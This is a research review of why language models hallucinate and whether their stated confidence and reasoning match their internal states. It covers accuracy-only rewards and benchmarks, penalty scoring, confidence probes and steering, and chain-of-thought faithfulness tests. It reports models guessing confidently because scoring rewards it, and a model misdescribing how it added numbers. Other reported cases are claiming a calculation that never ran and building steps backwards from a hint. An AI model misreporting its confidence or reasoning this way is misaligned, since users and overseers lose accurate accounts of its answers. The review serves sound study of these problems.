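Much of the training for mathematics, programming and factual questions uses an automatic check, which typically gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" if it has any chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

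The same reward can make a model's repeated answers agree more than they should. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and these match each answer's chance of being right. Sampling from them gives the right answer 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Always giving the most likely answer is right 60% of the time, so the reward favours moving all the probability there. Ten samples would then all give the same answer, even though it has only a 60% chance of being right. Real training doesn't go that far on every question, but a reward for accuracy can remove the disagreement that sampling methods use to estimate confidence.

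These rewards explain the confident tone less well. If the check covers only the date, "It was 7 March" and "My best guess is 7 March" earn the same point. Hedging doesn't affect the score unless the check counts a hedged guess as a refusal.

AbstentionBench found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer, which fits this explanation of guessing. Yona and colleagues cite this finding alongside other studies in which extended reasoning often increased hallucinations. They suggest that current training rewards a model for carrying a line of reasoning through to an answer.

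### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also use benchmarks to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release. Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten tests that featured in four influential leaderboards in June 2025 gave a model any credit for admitting that it didn't know.

| Credit for "I don't know" | Tests |
|---|---|
| None | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR, SWE-bench, *Humanity's Last Exam* |
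| Partial | WildBench |

WildBench uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6, and an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could easily score lower than a partly invented answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models by accuracy, though it also reports their calibration error.

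Nine of the ten tests don't reward admitting ignorance, and the ten include tests that OpenAI and Google quoted when they released models. Ten is a small sample, though, and some lesser-known tests do reward admitting ignorance.

OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly but also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-thinking-mini. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in the *Nature* version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and got somewhat different figures. They also ran it with an added instruction telling the models to make their best guess because only right answers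 would earn credit.

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Blog post, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess, 2026 | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

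When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Its lower score in the other runs came from declining questions, not from knowing less.

The figures also show that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. Without the instruction to guess, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of all questions, but only about 9% of those extra answers were right. They raised the share of all questions it got right by 5.8 percentage points and the share it got wrong by 55.9. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would count this as an improvement.

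This comparison doesn't prove that benchmarks caused o4-mini to guess. OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and the two models differ in many other ways. It is plausible that accuracy scores lead developers to build models that guess, but a direct test would need models trained for different benchmarks.

### Making wrong answers cost points

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. A model that is right with probability *q* then expects:

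*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should say "I don't know". At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and the same model should answer, because it would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

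Exams for people have used such penalties for wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They also want these rubrics in the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence on which models look best.

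To show how scoring affects developers' choices, they tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it declined to answer. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they could be off by a point.

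| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered all four models' accuracy but raised their scores when each error carried a one-point penalty. GPT-5's score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

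The models did less well when the question stated the penalty and they had to decide for themselves whether to answer. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error does not make it cautious enough, at least if its training never rewarded caution.

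Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could therefore do well on a test that states the penalty for wrong answers and still guess when a user asks it a question without one.

Some evaluations already penalise errors. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy on its AA-Omniscience test. According to Live in the Future, a website that relays the figures, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on that test in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of 86%. If that rate is the share of wrong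 answers among the questions it didn't get right, the model answered 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only 6%, so measuring these errors had evidently not stopped it from guessing.

### Circuits that raise stated confidence

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. A circuit is a set of the network's components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers can test whether a circuit matters by changing its activity while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. *Wired for Overconfidence* identifies a small circuit that inflates the confidence a model states, and reports that changing the circuit's activity substantially improves calibration.

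If a circuit of a few components pushes stated confidence up, part of the problem lies in how the model reports its confidence, and developers might fix that part without teaching the model anything new. Finding the circuit would show where the inflation happens but wouldn't explain why training produced it. To investigate the cause, researchers could look for the same circuit before and after each stage of training. If it were already active after pre-training, preference training could not be its original cause.

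Cacioli found a similar gap between a small model's stated confidence and the information inside its network. The stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of only 0.554. Cacioli trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network, and the best probe reached 0.837 on trivia questions it had not been trained on. The network evidently contained information about its errors that the stated percentages did not reflect. However, this result is for one small model, and the probe's training questions came from the same trivia collection.

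### Can models tell their errors from their knowledge?

Yona and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They argue that models hallucinate less than they used to mainly because they know more facts, not because they have become better at recognising what they don't know. If a model can't tell its errors from its knowledge, penalising wrong answers will make it decline many questions it would have answered correctly. Yona and colleagues' simulation of abstention showed that this loss can be large, and developers may be unwilling to accept it.

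They point to four kinds of evidence:

- On a corrected version of SimpleQA, most leading models decline few questions and make many errors. The models that decline more also give fewer right answers, and none combines high accuracy with few errors.
- Probes that detect false statements often fail on new kinds of questions.
- Models sometimes give a wrong answer consistently and with high internal confidence.
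- Researchers trained models to confess when they had broken rules on purpose, but this did not carry over to hallucinations.

The SimpleQA pattern is weak evidence for either side, because models trained to maximise accuracy would also decline few questions. The failed confessions are stronger evidence because those models had been trained to admit faults. A lack of incentive is therefore a less likely explanation, although the training may not have covered this kind of error.

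OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain, and that recognizing when to abstain can be easier than answering correctly. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, but the decision is harder when a model has partial knowledge. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. But calibration alone doesn't identify which answers a model should withhold, as Ben's constant 60% showed.

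The results from the *Nature* paper suggest that both explanations are partly right. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 compared two of their own answers, they removed about two-thirds of their errors and lost about 14% of their right answers. A rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped confidence scores gives a similar loss of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues collected. These models could detect many of their errors, but by default they answered anyway. GPT-5 still gave a wrong answer to 14% of the questions, though, and better incentives can't remove errors that the model can't detect.

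A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one rewarded only for accuracy and the other also penalised for errors, with the penalty stated in each question. Researchers would then plot right answers against wrong ones for each copy at several levels of caution. If the penalty only made the second copy decline more questions, both copies' results would fall on the same curve, and the limit would be the model's ability to recognise its errors. If the second copy gave more right answers for the same number of wrong ones, the accuracy-only reward had been limiting that ability.

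Probes could help explain the result if researchers tested them on subjects absent from the probes' training. If a probe still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did, that would suggest the model fails to report information it has, which better rewards might fix. If even the best probes failed, that would support Yona and colleagues, though a better probe might still find the information.

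## Does a model's wording match its internal confidence?

Researchers can test whether a model expresses its uncertainty by comparing the confidence of its wording with its internal confidence. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a way to compare a model's wording with its internal confidence in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), and Yona and colleagues restated it in 2026. They call the goal faithful uncertainty, which means a model should sound only as sure of a claim as its likelihood of making that claim again justifies. Decisiveness is how sure a sentence sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the claim is true does not affect the comparison.

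### Scoring one answer

The method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate assertions.
2. Score the decisiveness of each one. This is the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone, and a second language model, called the judge, estimates it.
3. Ask the model the same question many more times. Its intrinsic confidence in an assertion is the share of new answers that don't contradict it.
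4. Average the gaps between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, and subtract the result from 1.

For an answer with *N* assertions, where *d*ᵢ is the decisiveness of assertion *i* and *c*ᵢ is the model's intrinsic confidence in it:

faithfulness = 1 − (1 / *N*) × Σ |*d*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Suppose someone asks about a little-known painter and the model replies, "She was born in Lyon in 1874 and probably studied in Paris." A researcher then samples 20 more answers.

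| Assertion | Decisiveness | Answers that don't contradict it | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Lyon | 1.00 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Born in 1874 | 1.00 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Studied in Paris | 0.70 | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The average gap is 0.23, so the answer scores 0.77. Nearly all of the loss comes from the year. If the model had written "possibly in 1874" and readers had taken that to mean 40%, the answer would have scored 0.97. Both scores can be calculated without knowing when the painter was born.

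Researchers differ on how to count a sample that doesn't mention a claim. Under the definition above, it counts as agreement because it doesn't contradict the claim. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, count it as half an agreement. If ten of the 15 answers that don't contradict "studied in Paris" never mention her studies, the model's confidence in that claim drops from 0.75 to 0.50.

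The judge is another source of error. Liu and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings and found correlations of 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts. With the scoring prompt from the 2024 paper, the correlation for short answers was only 0.21.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier researchers had checked their judge against only 18 phrases. They instead collected human ratings of thousands of hedged sentences. On a 100-point scale, the 2024 scoring method was typically off by about 17 points, even with GPT-5 as the judge, while a small model they trained on human ratings was off by about 7.

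Those 7 points understate how much readers vary, because Tao and colleagues kept only the 50,000 ratings' closest quarter or so to the average. They acknowledge that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another could take it to mean 70%. In the painter example, the gaps of 0.05 are therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap of 0.60 is a real mismatch.

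### What a score of 0.5 means

An average of these scores can be misleadingly high for a model that is rarely unsure. For example, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.95 if its intrinsic confidence is 0.95 on every question.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the scores within each bin, and average the ten results, so that each level of confidence counts equally. They call this measure conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores close to 0 in the lowest bin and close to 1 in the highest, so its overall score is 0.5.

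Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, and report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. This makes the models look better than they may be, because unrelated wording can score well above 0.5. If a model gives every claim the same decisiveness *d*, the average gap over all levels of confidence is [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²] / 2, so:

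cMFG = 1 − [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²] / 2

This equals 0.5 only when *d* is 1 or 0, meaning that the model always sounds certain that it is right or always sounds certain that it is wrong. A model that put "probably" before every claim, with a decisiveness of 0.75, would score 0.69. One that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, even though its hedges would be as useless to a reader as Ben's constant 60%.

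A cMFG of up to 0.75 therefore does not prove that a model hedges in the right places. To prove this, researchers also need to show that the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its intrinsic confidence.

### Prompts that ask for hedges

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them from 2024, on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, science and unanswerable questions. When the models were given no instruction about uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They mostly sounded certain even when they gave conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

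Some of the lowest scores are weak evidence about the models' wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on one dataset. Even the worst possible wording would score at least 0.2 if every bin contained answers, so the zeros must come from empty bins.

Simply asking the models to express uncertainty helped. They averaged between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of four simple requests for each dataset, and the exact wording made little difference. Liu and colleagues then tested five models with 12 prompts that were more elaborate, using techniques such as worked examples, step-by-step instructions and promised rewards. These raised a model's average by at most 0.08 over the simple request.

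Their own method, MetaFaith, uses one language model to write instructions for another. The instructions describe the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. These instructions raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction and by up to 0.24 over the simple request, and largely preserved accuracy. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

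Liu and colleagues also removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept only the advice on hedging. The ranges below cover instructions written by two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a set of trivia questions.

| Model | Simple request | Advice on hedging only | Full MetaFaith instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
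| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Advice on hedging produced between half and three-quarters of the gain by itself. Adding the description of self-awareness raised every model's score by a few more points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this description is crucial. But none of these scores exceeds 0.75, the score a model would get by sounding 50% sure of everything. The instructions may have led the models to hedge in the right places, or just to hedge more.

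A correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help to tell these apart. Liu and colleagues calculated one for the simpler prompts from dataset averages. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation could have been due to chance. For MetaFaith, they used cMFG and accuracy instead.

Tao and colleagues compared hedges with accuracy in newer models and found better evidence that asking a model to hedge can change more than its tone. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain raised the AUROC of its wording from 0.62 to 0.82, which hedging every answer equally could not have done. Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence, so some of the gain may come from better choices about when to decline. The same request raised GPT-5's AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53.

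### Does "probably" always mean the same thing?

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be informative. If it always said "perhaps" when its intrinsic confidence was 80%, readers could learn to interpret the word that way.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models' wording matches their internal confidence, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They asked the models to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each model and dataset, they then averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge. If a model's confidence averages 0.80 in the sentences where it writes "probably", then "probably" means 0.80 for that model on that dataset. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

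They then used these meanings to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. Each error below is the average difference between predicted and actual confidence. The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' meanings within a dataset, divided by their average.

| Model | Error on the same dataset | Error on other datasets | Spread of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
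| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

GPT-5's phrases had fairly stable meanings within a dataset, but someone who learned those meanings on one subject and applied them to another would be off by 26 points on average. This is partly because the same phrase tended to go with higher confidence on easier datasets.

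Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much more consistent, but its phrases also barely differ in meaning. If they meant 0.80 confidence on average, a spread of 0.08 would put a typical phrase only about 6 points from that average. Confidence is easy to predict from such phrases because they all correspond to nearly the same level.

The phrases' ranking by confidence seemed more stable across datasets than their exact meanings. For most models, a phrase that went with high confidence on one dataset also did so on others, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. With many of these models, a reader can learn something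 about confidence from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but can learn little from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

Liu and Cohan also tried instructions like MetaFaith's on four models. The spread of meanings shrank in all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Such instructions had raised cMFG in the earlier study, but here they made hedges harder to tell apart. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the higher score comes from models hedging more evenly.

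### Reasoning models

Models that write a long chain of thought are harder to score. Two samples may solve the same problem by different routes, so their steps don't line up, and each step depends on the ones before it. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, dealt with this by scoring the decisiveness of each step and comparing it with three estimates of the model's confidence in that step:

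- Hidden states. This method combines token probabilities with numbers from inside the network that show how closely a step relates to the previous one. It also carries part of the earlier steps' confidence forward.
- Token probabilities. Confidence is high when the network gives nearly all its probability to one token at a time.
- Sampling. The model restarts ten times from the point just before the step, and a judge counts how many of the continuations are consistent with the original step.

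The tests covered seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and five datasets of varying difficulty in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Much of the detail comes from two models, QwQ-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters.

Both models often sounded sure when they were wrong. The small DeepSeek model got 6% of the questions right on *Humanity's Last Exam* and 63% on competition mathematics, but its average decisiveness only rose from 0.68 to 0.83.

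Gani and colleagues report scores mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, but they use a modified measure, cMFG\*, whose scores aren't comparable with cMFG scores. cMFG\* averages only over the range of confidence that a model uses, because many bins would otherwise be empty. A model whose confidence always lies between 0.7 and 0.9 gets a cMFG\* of 0.80 if it always sounds certain, and 0.95 if it always sounds 80% sure. By comparison, a model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of 0.50 when its confidence spans the full range.

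The three estimates of confidence often disagreed about the same text. For QwQ-32B on *Humanity's Last Exam*, average confidence was 0.82 from hidden states, 0.70 from sampling and 0.61 from token probabilities, while decisiveness was 0.55. The model's wording was therefore far too cautious compared with the hidden-state estimate, but only slightly too cautious compared with the token-probability estimate.

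Across all the tests, the correlation between a chain of thought's decisiveness and the model's confidence was 0.63 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when it was estimated by sampling. Gani and colleagues explain that token probabilities closely follow the surface wording of the text. Decisiveness is also a property of the wording, so the higher correlation is weaker evidence that wording matches confidence than it first appears. The token estimate also has no natural scale. The researchers divided the raw figure by 8 to fit it between 0 and 1, and a different divisor would have changed every gap.

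#### Prompts and reasoning training

Two prompts that had helped ordinary models, including one in the style of MetaFaith, barely changed the reasoning models' average cMFG\*. This held for all three estimates of confidence, even though the prompts improved accuracy.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared ordinary versions of two 2024 models with versions that other researchers had trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on graduate-level science questions, with confidence estimated from hidden states:

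| Model | Version | Decisiveness | Confidence | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The training made both models sound much less sure, with more hesitation and self-correction, but their estimated confidence rose slightly, so they had apparently learned only the style of a doubtful reasoner.

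This evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered two small models and two datasets and left out the sampling estimate. The models also learned by imitating another model's text, and reinforcement learning might have a different effect. The scores average over every step of the chain of thought, but many users read only the final answer. Tao and colleagues found that about 1,000 tokens of reasoning made the hedges in GPT-5's answers fit its accuracy better. Both results can be true, because the doubt a model expresses while reasoning may not reflect its confidence, even if reasoning improves the hedges in its final answer.

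### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the network

A network processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, which can be pictured as a point in space. A linear probe gives each number a weight, and the weights define a direction. The further a point lies in that direction, the higher the probe's prediction.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two such probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, all from 2023 or 2024. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. The other predicted the confidence the model would state when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

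Both probes worked reasonably well. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, they explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. But the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions.) The network contained information about its chances of being right, but its stated confidence largely did not reflect that information.

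Right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two probes can also share information that a comparison of single directions misses. Miao and Ungar checked for this by comparing sets of ten accuracy directions with sets of ten confidence directions. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets (79 degrees), which supports their conclusion.

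They also measured the directions another way, by subtracting the network's average state on low-confidence questions from its average state on high-confidence ones, and doing the same for accuracy. With this method, the two directions were somewhat aligned when the model only rated its confidence, reaching 0.26. They were opposed when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, reaching −0.63.

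Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the network treats effort as a sign of confidence. But their prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, so the model gives its figure before writing any reasoning. The result supports asking for confidence separately, though it doesn't show that a chain of thought distorts the stated confidence.

### Steering stated confidence

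A probe can show that a network contains information, but not whether the network uses it. To test whether the confidence direction affects the output, Miao and Ungar used steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the network's numbers while it generates text.

They first asked each question with 11 different notes that encouraged higher or lower confidence. For each question, they took the network's average state when it stated confidence above 75% and subtracted its average state when it stated confidence below 25%. They then averaged these differences over many questions. Comparing each question with itself kept its topic and difficulty from affecting the result.

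Adding this direction raised stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B stated an average confidence of 66% without steering, 29% with strong negative steering and 93% with strong positive steering. Directions learned from mathematics also changed stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only weakly in Qwen.

To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar let the accuracy probe choose the steering. The probe estimates the model's chance of answering correctly before it starts to write. A program then looks up how much steering would, on average, make the model state that figure, and applies it while the model rates its confidence. The model solves the problem in a separate run. On mathematics problems, ECE fell in all three models:

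| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its figures range from 3.4-fold for Qwen to 10.6-fold for Mistral.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lack a way to report it. The steering results don't fully establish this, because the probe supplies the right figure and the steering only makes the model repeat it. A developer could show users the probe's estimate directly, but the paper's comparison doesn't include that option. Miao and Ungar also trained the probe on questions with known answers, which makes the method a kind of calibration, despite the word "faithfulness" in the title.

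Even so, the gap between the probe and the stated figure is hard to dismiss, especially since Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. Larger and newer models may differ.

*How do LLMs compute verbal confidence* (Kumaran et al., 2026) examines when a model works out its confidence. According to Miao and Ungar's summary, Kumaran and colleagues copied internal states between runs and steered the network. They found that the model stores a confidence signal at tokens next to the answer, then retrieves it when it states a confidence figure. The signal also reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

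If so, the stated percentage is not simply invented when the user asks for it. It would also mean that a model rating its chances before answering, as in Miao and Ungar's main tests, may rely on different information from one that has just answered.

### Is faithfulness the right goal?

Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because a model only has to match its wording to its internal confidence, whereas avoiding errors takes information about the world that it may not have. Developers can also score faithfulness on questions whose answers nobody knows.

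They add that faithful wording would preserve useful answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 60% intrinsic confidence, and 60 are right. To avoid the 40 errors by abstaining, the model would have to withhold all 100 answers. If it hedges instead, the user still gets the 60 right answers, with a warning. For a model that can search the web, the same signal could indicate when to search.

Yona and colleagues also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. This would lower the hallucination count without correcting any answers. The user in the example would still receive 40 wrong answers, and the hedge wouldn't show which ones they are. The example also assumes that 60% intrinsic confidence means 60% accuracy, which researchers can test only by checking answers. They can therefore score faithfulness without knowing whether the answers are correct, but they need that information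 to decide how far to trust a hedge.

#### Consistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly faithful when it sounds certain, because its wording matches its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only improving the model's knowledge can fix.

Training may make a model's internal confidence exceed its accuracy more often, because a reward for right answers only can teach the model to give the same answer every time, even if that answer has just a 60% chance of being right. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence would then express complete certainty and mislead the user 40% of the time. Yona and colleagues therefore want training methods that preserve the uncertainty a model has after pre-training.

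#### Agreement is only a proxy

The share of samples that agree depends on how a program draws them. If it always picks the most probable token, every sample is identical, so agreement is 100% whatever probabilities the network computed. Gani and colleagues, whose three estimates disagree, suggest that a model may have no single internal confidence for its words to match. Researchers should report several estimates until they can show which one best predicts something readers care about, such as accuracy or whether the model would change its answer.

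#### Style without substance

A model might also learn when hedging is expected instead of basing its hedges on its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example "always hedge when the prompt contains rare entities". A model that followed this rule would often hedge correctly, because models tend to be unsure about obscure people and places, and it would score well for faithfulness on many tests.

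Researchers could test whether a model follows a rule of hedging about obscure people by asking pairs of questions about equally obscure people, chosen so that the model's sampled answers agree on one question and conflict on the other. If the model's hedging depends on its internal state, it should hedge only the second answer, whereas a model following the rule would hedge both. Researchers could also change the network's internal state directly and see whether the model's reports change to match. Yona and colleagues also mention testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can.

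Even a model that passed all these tests might still not tell readers why it is uncertain. Its confidence can be low because it has no memory of the fact, or because the question is ambiguous, as when two painters share a name. The user should look for a source in the first case and ask a clearer question in the second. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to identify the cause of their uncertainty and write "I don't recall the year" or "it depends which painter you mean" instead of "possibly 1874".

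## Do the reasons and sources a model shows account for its answer?

The argument a model shows can justify its answer by giving reasons to believe it, explain how the model reached it, or do both. A reader can check the reasons directly, but nobody can confirm from the text alone that the model reached its answer that way.

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. The income is low, and the bank's rules allow a refusal for that reason, so the justification is valid. But if the model would have approved someone from a different postcode with the same income, income doesn't explain the decision.

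A reader who can check the whole argument needs only the justification. A proof's validity, for example, doesn't depend on how the model found it. The explanation matters when the reader can't check every step, wants to predict what the model will do in other cases, or suspects an improper influence. The bank's auditor needs the explanation because each refusal might look reasonable even if postcodes determined them all.

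### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation of its answer can be quite different from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced activity inside the network and found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

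The reply correctly justifies 95, because carrying the 1 does give that sum, but it misdescribes how the model got the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Nothing in that process makes the explanation match the method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and found that they represent numbers as a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, which isn't the method taught in school either.

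Claude gave its explanation after a one-word answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may influence it. Anthropic's researchers traced some of these too. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the network as well as in the text. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

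These tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what they show may be an artefact of the method. People need a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most research on chains of thought therefore relies on changing the text and observing whether the answer changes, without examining the model's internal computation.

### Changing the steps

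A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by interfering with the chain in four ways:

- Cut it short and ask for the answer. If the answer never changes, the model had probably settled on it before writing the steps.
- Insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
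- Replace the chain with dots. If accuracy still improves, the benefit comes from extra computation that the text doesn't reveal.
- Reword it. If accuracy falls, the exact phrasing may have carried information that a reader can't see.

One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that chain, the model continued from the altered figure and calculated 6%. None of the options matched, so it chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

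The table shows results for five of the eight tasks. In the last two columns, 0 means the interference never changed the answer, and higher values mean it changed the answer more often.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of cutting it short | Effect of a mistake |
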